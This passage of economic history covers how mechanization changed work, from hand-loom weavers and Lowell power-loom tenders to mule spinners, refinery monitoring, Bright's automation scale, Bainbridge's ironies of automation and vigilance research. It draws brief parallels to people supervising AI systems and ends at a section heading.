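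To mechanize the tomato harvest, researchers at the University of California bred a tough tomato that ripened all at once and developed a machine to pick it. Californian growers had little reason to buy the machine while the bracero program supplied them with seasonal workers from Mexico. The program ended in 1964, and by the end of the decade machines harvested nearly all of the state's tomatoes for canning. People still picked most tomatoes for the fresh market, where shoppers notice bruises. The machine succeeded where customers would accept a product that suited it, as with the standard-sized lasts in the shoe factory.

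Nobody has found an equivalent solution for fresh strawberries. Several companies had tested picking robots on farms by 2025, but people still picked nearly the whole crop. Many pickers in the United States come from Mexico, some on temporary farm-work visas. In October 2025 the Department of Labor changed the formula for these visa holders' minimum pay, lowering it in most states. Lower pay makes it harder for robots to compete, just as the braceros' low pay once did for the tomato harvester.

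### Britain's hand-loom weavers

Mechanization both helped and harmed the hand-loom weavers of Britain's cotton industry within a single lifetime. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but only 300 hours on the best machines by about 1795. Women who spun at home suffered first. Allen reports that their earnings fell from 12 pence a day in 1770 to 5 pence in 1795. But weavers still had to turn the cheap yarn into cloth by hand, because no satisfactory weaving machine existed. Merchants needed far more weavers, and thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up the trade.

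Acemoglu and Johnson bring together the best available figures, most of which the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Workers in cotton factories | Hand-loom weaver's weekly pay, in shillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1801 | 164,000 | 83,000 | Nearly 27 (1797–1804) |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 20 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 8.25 |
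| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 6.25 (1830) |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

The figure of 27 shillings comes from an 1835 parliamentary committee investigating the weavers' complaints, so it may slightly overstate their earnings in the good years. Other evidence supports the general pattern. In 1806 a weaver working at home earned about twice as much as a cotton factory worker, but by 1820 the weaver earned about a fifth less.

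The power loom seems to have come too late to explain the whole collapse in hand weavers' pay. Pay fell by 59 percent between 1806 and 1820, yet in 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms and 11,000 factory weavers, against 240,000 hand weavers. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom, and Allen dates serious competition to the 1820s. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, nevertheless attributes the whole collapse to the power loom in its summary of this research.

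Crowding in the trade probably did more of the early damage. The number of hand-loom weavers rose by 30 percent over those fourteen years. A loom was cheap, and a family could weave at home. The boom had created plenty of work, but most weavers had little protection against newcomers, who could soon learn the same skills.

The power loom then prevented pay from recovering. Merchants paid weavers by the piece, and they would not pay more for weaving a yard by hand than it cost to have a factory weave it. This puts a ceiling on earnings:

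highest weekly pay = factory's weaving cost per yard × yards woven by hand per week

Each improvement in the power loom reduced the labor a factory needed to make a given amount of cloth. By the mid-1820s, according to a historian whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, a power loom produced up to seven and a half times as much cloth as a hand loom. At that rate, and at the factory wage of about 10 shillings a week, the labor to match a hand weaver's weekly output would have cost a factory less than 1.5 shillings. Hand weavers could compete only because factories also had to pay for looms, buildings and steam engines.

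Weavers could raise their earnings only by working longer. In the good years they reportedly worked four days a week, but by the 1830s they were working perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. After loom repairs, rent and similar costs, the family in 1833 had 7.75 shillings left for food, clothing and everything else.

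Yet the number of hand-loom weavers did not fall during the 1820s, even as the number of power looms grew, reaching at least 100,000 by 1833. Falling pay kept the old method competitive, as the wage cut did in the example of the $1.80 machine. More than 80 percent of the jobs that existed in 1831 were gone within twenty years, although the trade would have looked healthy that year to anyone judging by employment alone.

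Weavers could not easily move to better-paid jobs. Cotton factories grew too slowly before the 1820s to absorb them all, and they hired mainly women and children. Lancashire had no other booming industry. Some weavers also stayed because they valued working at home, choosing their own hours and having their families around them. They accepted lower pay in return for this independence, although many may have had no other job to go to.

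Their decline may have changed the mind of the economist David Ricardo. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". The history of spinning seemed to support this view, because weaving had employed so many of the people displaced by spinning machines. Two years later, he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and admitted that his opinion had changed considerably.

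Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers influenced Ricardo. In 1817 he had heard and rejected the argument that machines could reduce the demand for labor. In 1819 he joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting over their pay, and these events may have persuaded him. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has identified when he changed his mind.

Other industries offered little compensation. In Allen's figures, the average British worker's real wage did not noticeably rise between 1770 and 1830, and grew only 5 percent in the 1830s. The economic historian Gregory Clark uses different price estimates and finds faster wage growth after 1815. Average wage growth depends heavily on which estimates are used, but hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed under either set.

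### Goods that sell because they are handmade

A craft worker can escape the ceiling if customers will pay more for the handmade version. Samuel found that Victorian manufacturers knew some buyers prized the artistic effects of handwork. In 1856 a tailors' union in Glasgow challenged anyone to find a sewing machine and operator that could beat a pair of tailors at making any garment a gentleman might wear. Gentlemen could afford the higher price of hand tailoring.

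The premium a craft needs depends on how much slower the hand method is and how much of the price goes to that task. Suppose weaving labor makes up 10 percent of the price of factory cloth. If a hand weaver takes seven and a half times as long and expects the same hourly wage, weaving labor rises to 75 percent of the original price. The cloth then has to sell for 65 percent more, even if no other cost rises. Few buyers will pay that for ordinary shirts and sheets.

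Harris Tweed, a Scottish woolen cloth, shows how small a lasting market for handmade goods can be. A 1993 act of Parliament reserves the name for cloth that people in the Outer Hebrides weave by hand at home, from yarn that mills on the islands spin by machine. Its weavers number in the low hundreds, roughly one for every thousand cotton hand-loom weavers in 1820. Buyers also pay for the wool, the designs and the connection with the islands, so hand weaving alone might support fewer weavers.

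## Tending machines in textile mills

Most of the weaving that British hand-loom weavers lost went to people who tended power looms. A power loom wove by itself, but it stopped every few minutes and could ruin cloth if nobody noticed a fault. Tending these machines paid badly in some mills and well in others.

### A weaver's hour

Woven cloth has long threads, called the warp, and a crosswise thread, called the weft, that passes over and under them. The power loom raised and lowered the warp, threw a shuttle carrying the weft from side to side, and pressed each new thread into place. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) uses mill records, weaving manuals and measurements on working looms in museums to work out which tasks this left to the weaver.

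The weaver's most frequent task was changing the shuttle. Its bobbin held enough weft for about 960 passes, or six and a half minutes at 150 passes a minute. The weaver stopped the loom, swapped the empty shuttle for a full one and restarted the loom, then put a fresh bobbin in the empty shuttle for the next change. The weaver also had to tie broken threads. The worst common accident was a "smash", in which the shuttle stuck in the warp and the loom drove it into the cloth, sometimes breaking hundreds of threads.

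Bessen's estimates make it possible to calculate how much attention one loom needed at the Boott Mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1876.

| Task | Running time between occasions | Time taken | Minutes per loom per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the shuttle | 6.4 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.7 |
| Refilling the spare shuttle | 6.4 minutes | 9 seconds | 1.3 |
| Mending broken weft | 24 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.5 |
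| Mending a broken warp thread | 40 minutes | 1 minute | 1.4 |
| Removing cloth and odd jobs | 12 hours | 10 minutes | 0.8 |
| Fitting a new warp | 64 hours | 1 hour | 0.8 |
| Repairing a smash | 83 hours | 50 minutes | 0.5 |
| All tasks | | | About 7 |

Helpers often did part of the longer jobs, but the table leaves out the time a weaver spent watching for faults. Until the 1870s, most American looms kept running after the weft broke or ran out, so a weaver who was slow to notice had to wind the loom back, possibly by hundreds of passes. In the 1870s, a device called the weft fork began to stop the loom automatically.

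The work was similar in Japanese silk weaving in the early twentieth century. The economic historian Tetsuji Okazaki found that power looms took over the routine motions and weavers concentrated on tasks such as stopping the loom and supplying thread.

### How many machines one person can mind

The number of machines in one worker's care is the worker's span. It has a simple upper limit:

maximum span = 60 ÷ minutes of attention each machine needs per hour

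At seven minutes a loom, a weaver could tend at most eight or nine looms, but weavers at the Boott Mills tended 5.7 on average. With six looms, a weaver had to change a shuttle roughly every 70 seconds, and threads broke at unpredictable moments in between. The more looms a weaver had, the more often two stopped at once, leaving one idle. A mill owner therefore had to weigh the cost of idle weavers against the cost of idle looms.

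A weaver can tend more looms if each one needs less attention. The Northrop loom, which American mills began to use in 1895, changed its own bobbins. Without the two shuttle tasks in the table, each loom needs about four minutes of work an hour, so one weaver could tend almost 15 looms at most. Running a loom faster doesn't raise this limit, because the bobbin empties sooner and the weaver has to return sooner. In Bessen's model, a faster loom makes more cloth per hour but needs the same amount of hands-on work per yard.

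The number of jobs then depends on how much cloth the mills sell:

weavers needed = yards of cloth per hour ÷ (looms per weaver × yards per loom per hour)

Suppose a mill has 1,200 looms and each needs 30 minutes of attention an hour. One weaver can mind two looms, so the mill employs 600 weavers. If an improvement cuts that to 20 minutes, each weaver can mind three looms and the mill needs only 400 weavers. To keep all 600, it has to run 1,800 looms and sell 50 percent more cloth. If the attention needed falls by half instead, sales have to double to keep them all. The same calculation applies to people who mind several AI systems at once, as long as someone can measure how much attention each system needs.

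### Learning to run a third loom

The number of looms each American weaver tended rose greatly during the nineteenth century. The table below combines Bessen's benchmarks for mills that made similar coarse cotton cloth. The first row is an estimate for a hand loom.

| Year | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom per hour | Minutes of weaving labor per yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 1 | 1.5 | 40 |
| 1835 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
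| 1855 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 1879, steam-powered mills | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

Labor per yard fell by almost half from 1835 to 1855, even though there was little new machinery. The figures for both years come from one room of 144 looms at the Lawrence Company in Lowell, which kept essentially the same looms until 1867.

During a depression in early 1842, the Lowell mills began giving weavers three looms instead of two. Even experienced weavers could not keep up, although the hands-on work should have left them plenty of spare time. By the task times above, adjusted for the older looms, it rose from roughly 16 minutes an hour to about 24. The mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent and took about a year and a half to return to the original speed.

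Bessen's explanation is that the weavers had to learn to anticipate stoppages, catch faults before they did much damage and coordinate their work across looms. The span formula can badly understate the attention a machine needs, because it adds up the time an experienced person spends on each intervention but leaves out the skill of knowing where to look.

New weavers learned slowly, and mills lost output while training them. A beginner might keep a loom weaving only 20 percent of the time, while the looms at the Lawrence Company averaged about 86 percent in 1835. Bessen estimates that a mill lost 2,783 yards of cloth training a weaver on two looms and 10,502 yards on three. Those losses equal about 29 working days of normal output on two looms and 73 on three.

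Mill owners would pay to train weavers only if the weavers stayed long enough to make up the cost. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, found that giving each weaver a third loom would have been unprofitable before 1842. Until then, most Lowell weavers were literate young women from New England farms who worked in the mills temporarily. Afterwards the mills hired more local residents, including Irish immigrants who could not read. Local workers stayed longer, although those who could not read learned more slowly. Cloth had also become cheaper relative to wages, so the output lost during training cost the mills less.

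Some historians have argued instead that the mills made weavers work harder. Caroline Ware and Hannah Josephson described the extra looms as exploitation, made easier by the arrival of poor immigrants. But 95 percent of the workforce was still Yankee in 1842. Bessen also points out that weavers had the strongest incentive to work hard in June and July of that year, before the mill cut its piece rate, but their output did not clearly rise until early 1844.

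This is good evidence that effort alone was not enough, though the weavers may well have worked harder too. Bessen attributes 2.5 percentage points of the 2.9 percent annual growth in output per weaver-hour between 1835 and 1855 to learning. He calculates this by subtracting the estimated effects of inventions and of substituting capital for labor, so the figure would also include any lasting increase in effort. He attributes between a third and a half of the growth over the whole century to learning.

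### More weaving jobs, but flat wages

Between 1810 and 1901, the labor needed to weave a yard of this cloth fell by 96 percent, so American mills had to sell about 25 times as much cloth to employ the same number of weavers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) reports that in the cotton industry as a whole, output per hour of labor rose almost thirtyfold during the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. These figures imply that cotton manufacturing needed more than three times as much labor at the end of the century as at the beginning.

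Bessen attributes the growth to how strongly customers responded to price. When cloth was expensive, most people owned little of it, and a lower price led them to buy more clothes and then curtains and other luxuries. He estimates that in 1810 a price cut of 1 percent raised sales by about 2.1 percent. If prices fall in line with labor costs, employment grows whenever a 1 percent price cut raises sales by more than 1 percent. By 1995 the same cut raised sales by only 0.02 percent, because people already had nearly all the cloth they wanted. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and imports caused some of the later losses.

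Demand for the product therefore matters as much as the number of machines each worker tends. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) also compared industries that adopted computers between 1984 and 2007. Computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing, where Bessen expected demand to be less responsive, and with slight job growth elsewhere.

Weavers' pay rose much later than their numbers did. At the Lawrence Company, hourly pay was only 9.6 percent higher in 1855 than in 1835, although each weaver produced about 80 percent more cloth an hour. Wages for unskilled men, whose work took less training, rose 23 percent over the same two decades.

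The move to three looms shows how this could happen. By January 1843 the mill had cut the piece rate by 28 percent. A weaver who ran three looms at full speed produced 50 percent more cloth and earned 8 percent more than before. While the looms were running 15 percent slower, the weaver would have earned about 8 percent less than before at the same rate.

A 2015 blog post about Bessen's research, *Does the historical record suggests that today's wage stagnation is temporary?*, reports that weavers' wages barely changed between 1830 and 1860 and then more than doubled by 1900. Few women who learned to run a power loom in the 1830s can still have been weaving when pay improved. The later increase was not purely a reward for skill, since unskilled wages in the United States also more than doubled over the century.

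Bessen (2011) argues in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* that power looms made skill more valuable in the remaining tasks, because a good weaver now affected the output of several machines. It is unclear why the mills did not have to pay for this skill sooner, but one likely reason is that a skill learned in a mill raises a worker's pay only if other employers will bid for it, and the Lowell mills were used to hiring beginners who soon left.

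### The machine built to replace the spinner

Cotton spinning had a different outcome. A spinning mule had a long row of spindles on a wheeled carriage. The carriage rolled out about five feet, stretching and twisting the cotton into thread, then rolled back while the spindles wound up the thread. On the early powered mules, the spinner still pushed the carriage back by hand and controlled the winding. This took strength and long practice. The men who could do it were well paid, and they went on strike.

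After a strike in the mid-1820s, mill owners asked the Manchester engineer Richard Roberts to build a spinning mule that didn't need a skilled spinner. He patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and a better version in 1830. Andrew Ure, a chemist who wrote in praise of the factory system, predicted in 1835 that mills would dismiss most of their male spinners and keep youths and children.

In Lancashire, however, men went on running the mules. The man in charge, by then called a minder, usually had a pair of mules and two assistants, known as the big piecer and the little piecer. The team joined broken threads while the carriages moved, supplied fresh cotton, removed the full spools of yarn and cleaned the machinery. The mill paid the minder for the team's output, and he paid the piecers out of that sum. Unions and employers agreed on printed lists of piece rates, the best known of them in Oldham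 and Bolton. These lists made it harder for a single mill owner to cut the rate when output rose.

In 1891, a minder in Oldham earned about 2.1 times as much per hour as his chief assistant, the big piecer. This ratio comes from the figures in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick 1981), which compares hourly earnings in Oldham with those of mule spinners in Massachusetts. The American spinner earned 32 percent more than the Oldham minder and 174 percent more than the big piecer. The figures for 1897 give almost the same ratio. Lancashire employers and some piecers tried to break up this arrangement, but neither group succeeded.

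### Control or skill

Lazonick argues that the self-acting mule removed much of the spinner's craft, but that minders kept their position because mill owners needed someone to control the workforce. The minder recruited the piecers, trained them and kept them working, which saved the owner from hiring more foremen. Spinners already had this authority before the new machine, and their unions defended it. An owner who wanted to abolish it faced a costly dispute while competing mills went on producing.

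Mary Freifeld challenged this account in a 1986 article in *Social History*. She argued that the self-acting mule was less automatic than its name suggested and that the minder still needed technical skill. For instance, he had to adjust the winding mechanism as the spools filled, and a mistake could break or tangle the yarn. Mill owners therefore had a technical reason not to hand the mules to women or youths at lower wages.

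Poor cotton made threads break more often and the minder's job harder, which supports part of Freifeld's argument. Lazonick quotes an 1889 report in which the spinners' union said that most disputes had once been about old machinery but were now about "bad work", the trade's term for poor spinning material. A mule that ran smoothly on good cotton could need constant attention on cheap cotton, and the team earned less because it produced less yarn.

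Skill explains the pay gap within the team less well. Many big piecers were grown men who had worked beside the same mules for years while waiting for a minder's job to open up. If they could already do most of the work, a shortage of skill cannot be the main reason they earned less than half as much as minders. The minders' control over who became a minder is a better explanation. But the two explanations are more compatible than the debate between them suggests, because skill probably did stop mills from replacing whole teams with newcomers during a dispute, which would have made the minders' control easier to defend.

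American mills also used self-acting mules, but their managers kept control of hiring and supervising the spinner's assistants. Massachusetts spinners earned more per hour despite lacking this authority, but American wages were generally higher, so the comparison does not isolate the authority's effect on pay. In Fall River, the Massachusetts city where many English spinners had settled, owners defeated several strikes in the 1870s.

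New England mills also switched sooner to ring frames, which twisted and wound the thread in one continuous motion. Women and young people could learn to tend these machines fairly quickly. The economists Lars Sandberg and Knick Harley attributed the faster switch to larger savings on labor in the United States. Lazonick recalculated the costs and found that ring frames saved labor in both countries, but that these savings did little to explain why New England adopted the frames faster. He criticized the earlier calculations for ignoring cotton costs, which differed because mules could spin cheaper grades.

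British minders kept their jobs for more than a century after Ure's prediction. The Ministry of Labour published a report on mule spinners' wages as late as 1946.

### What made tending a good job

Lowell's weavers had a skill that took months to learn and greatly affected output, yet for decades they gained little from it. Skill alone was therefore not enough to make tending well paid. The minders also negotiated their piece rates and controlled entry to the job, while the Lowell mills set both the piece rates and the number of looms each weaver tended. The weavers walked out briefly over a pay cut in 1834, but the walkout failed.

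British weavers' unions resisted increases in the number of looms each weaver tended, and mills responded by running the looms faster. *Cotton Mill Efficiency And Machinery*, an old account of the trade, reports that the unions also objected to automatic looms because they feared job losses and extra work without a proportionate increase in earnings. Assigning fewer looms to each weaver kept more people employed per loom, but it also limited how much cloth each weaver produced and therefore how much a mill could afford to pay.

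Why a span grows also matters, because it affects how easily the worker can be replaced. At Lowell in the 1840s, the span grew because weavers got better at the job, so an experienced weaver became more costly to replace and had at least a potential claim to higher pay. The weft fork, which stopped the loom when the weft ran out, raised the span partly by making skill less important. A weaver who was slow to notice lost some running time but no longer had to wind back the cloth. Such an improvement lets one person mind more machines but makes that person easier to replace.

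## Watching automatic plant

A weaver had to tend a power loom every few minutes, but an operator in an oil refinery or chemical plant with automatic controls may go a whole shift without correcting anything. The company still pays someone to be there because an unhandled fault can spoil the product, wreck equipment or start a fire. This work, called standby monitoring, is the closest parallel in past waves of mechanization to supervising an AI system that works by itself.

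### From turning valves to reading dials

Automatic control works as a loop. An instrument measures the temperature in a vessel, a controller compares it with a target, and a motor adjusts the fuel valve to reduce the difference. A worker used to read the thermometer and turn the valve. With the loop in place, the worker watches the instruments and takes over if something fails.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation*, a collection of articles from 1960, describes how a refinery with about 660 employees modernized between 1948 and 1956. Its old stills had to stop for 22 hours out of every 72 so that workers could clear out coke, a hard carbon residue. The units that replaced them in 1949 shut down only about twice a year. By 1956 the refinery could process 57 percent more crude oil a day with almost exactly the same number of employees.

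The operating crews kept their old job titles, but they spent more time monitoring instruments and less time adjusting controls by hand. The coke cleaners, whose work was filthy and fairly well paid, lost the most. The new equipment needed only 21 of the 83 men. The refinery moved the other 62 to lower-paid jobs, and none had regained his old pay rate by the time of the study.

At 1956 wage rates, the 1948 mix of jobs would have paid an average of $2.69 an hour, the same as the 1956 mix. The average fell slightly in operations and rose slightly in maintenance, where the refinery needed more people to repair instruments and pipes. Refinery workers earned more than most factory workers, but the company set no special rates for the modernized units, so the new controls do not explain their higher pay.

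### Bright's 17 levels

James Bright, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied 13 American plants that used advanced machinery for his 1958 book *Automation and Management*. He ranked machines on a 17-level scale by how much control they had taken over from the worker.

| Levels | What controls the work | Steps on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The worker | Bare hands; hand tool; powered hand tool; power tool guided by hand |
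| 5–8 | A fixed pattern | Single repeated cycle; programmed sequence; remote control of a group of machines; machine that starts when material arrives |
| 9–11 | The worker, using the machine's measurements | Measures; signals an error; records performance |
| 12–14 | The machine, choosing among set responses | Changes speed or position; rejects bad pieces; selects the right operation |
| 15–17 | The machine, adjusting itself | Corrects after the operation; corrects during it; anticipates what will be needed |

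On Bright's scale, a worker with a hand-cranked drill is at level 2, and one who guides a drill press is at level 4. At level 6 the press runs through a programmed sequence, at level 10 it signals that a hole is too wide, and at level 16 it corrects the cut while drilling. Bright rated each operation in a plant separately because even celebrated automatic factories combined very advanced machines with hand work.

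Bright concluded that the skill an operator needs rises over the early levels of mechanization and then falls, whereas many people had expected automation to require more skilled workers. An operator needs more control to use a power tool than a hand tool, but later machines do the guiding, then the measuring and finally the correcting. The dozen or so worker contributions Bright considered, including dexterity, education and responsibility, did not all peak at the same level.

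According to Unterberger's *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, a paper for a 1963 meeting of labor arbitrators, researchers broadly agreed that an automated job seems to need more skill and responsibility than the old one if the operator has to bring the process back under control after a fault. If the machine corrects itself or shuts down, and the operator only has to call somebody, the job seems to need less.

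Bright chose his thirteen plants for their machinery, so they are not a representative sample, and his curve summarizes his judgments of skill, not measurements. Few machines of the 1950s had reached the top levels, so the evidence is thinnest where he thought skill fell furthest. The scale also leaves out management's choices. Cappelli's 1996 review of research on skill cites a study of programmable machine tools in which the same equipment affected skill differently from one workplace to another, depending partly on the union's power.

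The timing of a study also affects what it finds. Unterberger describes a pulp-mill operator who spent several months working both on the mill floor and in a new control room, where the engineers relied on him to check each automatic adjustment and often correct it. Once the equipment ran smoothly, he no longer used that skill. A researcher who visited during the installation would have concluded that automation raised skill, while one who came a year later might have concluded the opposite. Researchers studying people who work with newly installed AI systems could easily mistake a temporary need for skill for a lasting one.

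Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, first published in 1974, used Bright's work as evidence, reprinting passages from his book and from his 1958 article on the same subject. Braverman's book became the best-known case for the view that managers use technology to deskill workers, in offices as well as factories.

### More schooling and higher pay

Historical data on whole industries seem to contradict Bright. *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (Goldin and Katz, 1996) uses the 1940 census to compare the schooling of male blue-collar workers aged 18 to 34. Across manufacturing, 27.4 percent had completed 12 years of school. The share was 43.2 percent in petroleum refining and 42.9 percent in dairy products, which both use continuous or batch processes, but only 10.7 percent in cotton manufacturing.

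Goldin and Katz then compared these figures with older data on each industry's equipment. Makers of oleomargarine, a butter substitute, had about three and a half times as much capital per worker in 1909 as lumber producers. A gap of that size was associated with a share of high-school graduates 7 percentage points higher in 1940. In 1929 oleomargarine workers earned 33 percent more than lumber workers. They estimated that the difference in capital would account for a 5 percent premium, and the greater use of purchased electricity for a 23 percent premium.

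Goldin and Katz explain the pattern with a model that divides manufacturing into two stages. Skilled workers install and maintain the machinery, and unskilled workers then use it to make the product:

output = A × (unskilled labor)^α × (working machinery)^(1 − α)

Here A measures overall productivity, and α is the share of total cost that goes to unskilled labor. Moving from an ordinary factory to a continuous process lowers α. Suppose skilled workers' wages make up half the cost of working machinery. If α is 0.6, unskilled workers receive 0.6 of total cost and skilled workers 0.2, so the skilled share of the wage bill is 25 percent. If α falls to 0.3, the skilled share rises to 54 percent.

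The census ranking doesn't isolate the effect of continuous processes. Aircraft workers ranked highest, at 52.4 percent, though they built planes piece by piece. A category that included cement, which is made in continuously running kilns, ranked near the bottom at 19.4 percent. Industries with new and technically complex products may have attracted educated workers regardless of the production method.

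### How both can be right

Bright studied how an operator's job changes as a machine takes over more of the control, while Goldin and Katz compared the workforces of different industries. An industry's workforce can become more skilled on average while its operators need less skill, because machines eliminate laborers' jobs and create work for repairers. Goldin and Katz's model assumes that everyone in the production stage is unskilled.

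But this explains only part of the conflict. Goldin and Katz found almost the same ranking of industries after they adjusted for age, state and broad occupation, so the high figures did not come just from having more craftsmen and fewer laborers. Employers were evidently hiring better-educated operators too. Job descriptions from around 1920 suggest practical reasons, such as the need to read technical drawings and understand chemical formulas.

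Employers may also have asked for more schooling than the work required. The refinery studied by the Bureau of Labor Statistics began requiring a high-school education in 1948 and added an entrance test with algebra and geometry in 1953. Management also wanted to consider qualifications when filling vacancies from within, while the union wanted seniority to decide. A 1956 strike settlement gave each job to the most senior applicant for a 30-day trial. The refinery filled about 40 jobs this way, and nobody questioned any worker's qualifications. But these were experienced employees, and a month without an emergency shows little about how someone would handle one.

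Researchers disagree about whether monitoring automatic equipment takes more skill than running the old machines. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technology and Employment* (1987) describes a survey of almost 200 case studies by Patricia Flynn, who concluded that monitoring took less skill, even when it carried more responsibility. Larry Hirschhorn looked at similar evidence and concluded that it took more, because operators had to respond quickly and correctly to breakdowns. Flynn's view fits most hours of the job better, but Hirschhorn's fits the few hours when an emergency threatens the plant's survival.

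The balance may also have changed over time. Kunst (2019) argues in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* that since the 1950s automation has reduced the demand for skilled craftsmen around the world, and with it the number of jobs in which people with little schooling could learn a valuable skill. Maintenance jobs were not necessarily safe either. Goldin and Katz quote a 1940 book which observed that new machines need many skilled machinists at first, but that improvements then eliminate much of this work. Cappelli, however, found that skill requirements rose in data on 56,000 production workers over eight years, partly because employers had added quality control and housekeeping to their jobs. He measured skill by job-evaluation points, which employers also use to set pay.

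### Putting a price on attention

In job evaluation, an employer scores each job on factors such as skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions, and the weighted total determines the pay grade. Bright described an electrical company that gave skill a weight of 3 and three other factors a weight of 1 each. Under that system, a job that scored 8 for skill and 5 for each other factor would total 39. If automation cut the skill score to 3, the total would fall to 28 even if the responsibility score rose to 9.

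Unterberger dealt with this problem twice for the same pulp-mill operator. At first the man worked beside two bleaching machines, testing the pulp and adjusting water and chemicals amid steam and a sickening smell. Unterberger gave him a higher grade because of the bad conditions. When they met again, the operator sat in an air-conditioned control room in a white shirt, watching all six of the mill's machines. He recorded readings, and if something went wrong he could slow or stop the process and call for help.

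Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, notes that employers often combine the pieces of several jobs left after automation into new ones. In this case, one operator covered machines that had previously needed three operators. The union wanted more pay for the added responsibility. The company argued that he deserved no extra points for responsibility because he could do little to prevent damage from the control room. A strict reading of the manual supported a lower grade, but this made both sides uneasy, and they eventually put off the case for good.

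Unterberger thought the company was now paying mainly for attentiveness, which the manual did not measure. On the mill floor, the steam and the smell had kept the operator alert. In the control room, instruments already recorded most of what the operator wrote down, and Unterberger believed the written log's real purpose was to keep the operator alert to the process. The same job might have received a higher grade under the steel industry's manual, which gave responsibility over half the weight and skill less than a quarter.

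Paul Lehoczky, an industrial engineer who replied to Unterberger, attributed the trouble to pressure to keep paying the customary wage for work that had become easier. He saw no fault in the manuals, whose designers had known about automatic machinery since the 1920s. Electronics specialists presented the opposite problem. They were so scarce that the pay set by the manuals was too low to hire them.

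Some employers and unions negotiated pay for time spent watching machines. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics collection, two rubber workers' union officials describe an agreement with the tire maker B. F. Goodrich. The company paid the base rate for 60 units of work an hour, and workers on piece rates could earn more by working faster. When the machine set the pace, the agreement credited a worker with 97.2 units an hour, or 62 percent above the base rate, even if the worker only observed. This compromise figure roughly preserved what fast workers had earned before.

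At Ford's stamping plant in Cleveland, managers insisted that automation had not changed the jobs enough to justify a new pay structure. Union members voted 2,240 to 159 to strike, and within days the company agreed to new job classes and higher wages. A large bakery created a grade of "specialists" for three jobs on its automatic equipment and paid them 18 cents an hour more than the previous top rate. These deals fit Lehoczky's explanation better than the idea that employers had learned to measure attention.

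High wages also add less to total costs in an automatic plant, because labor is a smaller share of them. A 20 percent raise increases total costs by 8 percent if wages are 40 percent of costs, but by only 1 percent if wages are 5 percent. Unterberger cited oil refining as an industry with low labor costs and high pay, although refinery managers could often keep their plants running through a strike.

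### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of what is wrong with the monitor's job in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She argued that designers see operators as unreliable and so try to automate as much as possible. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave operators with an unplanned mix of tasks that they could not work out how to automate.

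The main tasks left to people are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at manual control, which deteriorates without use. It also requires knowledge of the plant, which people recall less easily if they rarely need it, and a sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition, but an operator facing a sudden failure may not have that much time.

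Failures that need a person are also likely to be unusual ones, so the operator needs more skill than before, not less. Better equipment makes practice rarer:

takeovers per operator per year = takeovers at the plant per year ÷ number of crews

With four crews and 12 takeovers a year, each operator handles about three a year. If engineers reduce takeovers to one every two years, each operator can expect one every eight years.

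People cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, as at the pulp mill, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions because it is faster or uses more information than a person can, the operator cannot check each one in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

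Bainbridge thought that the automatic plants of her day benefited from operators who had learned their skills under manual control. Later operators would not have that experience, and the same problem may arise with people who check AI output without ever having done the work themselves. She also thought pay for such jobs caused trouble because workers who had lost the skilled part of their job might insist on high wages as the last sign of their former status.

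### How attention declines

The claim about concentration came from wartime research. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a two-hour test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, one each second. Participants had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times each half hour at irregular intervals.

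In results Mackworth published in 1948, participants missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half hour. Most of the decline therefore happened within the first hour. He could prevent it by having participants alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or by telling them after each double jump whether they had caught it.

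Rare signals are harder to catch even in a short task. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners look for weapons in X-rayed bags. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of them. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent. So as a machine makes fewer errors, its supervisor may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

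These experiments used volunteers, artificial tasks and signals that were easy to overlook. A control-room operator has alarms, colleagues and a strong reason to prevent accidents. But the laboratory signals were far more frequent than serious faults in a good plant, and participants knew exactly what to look for.

### Pilots and doctors out of practice

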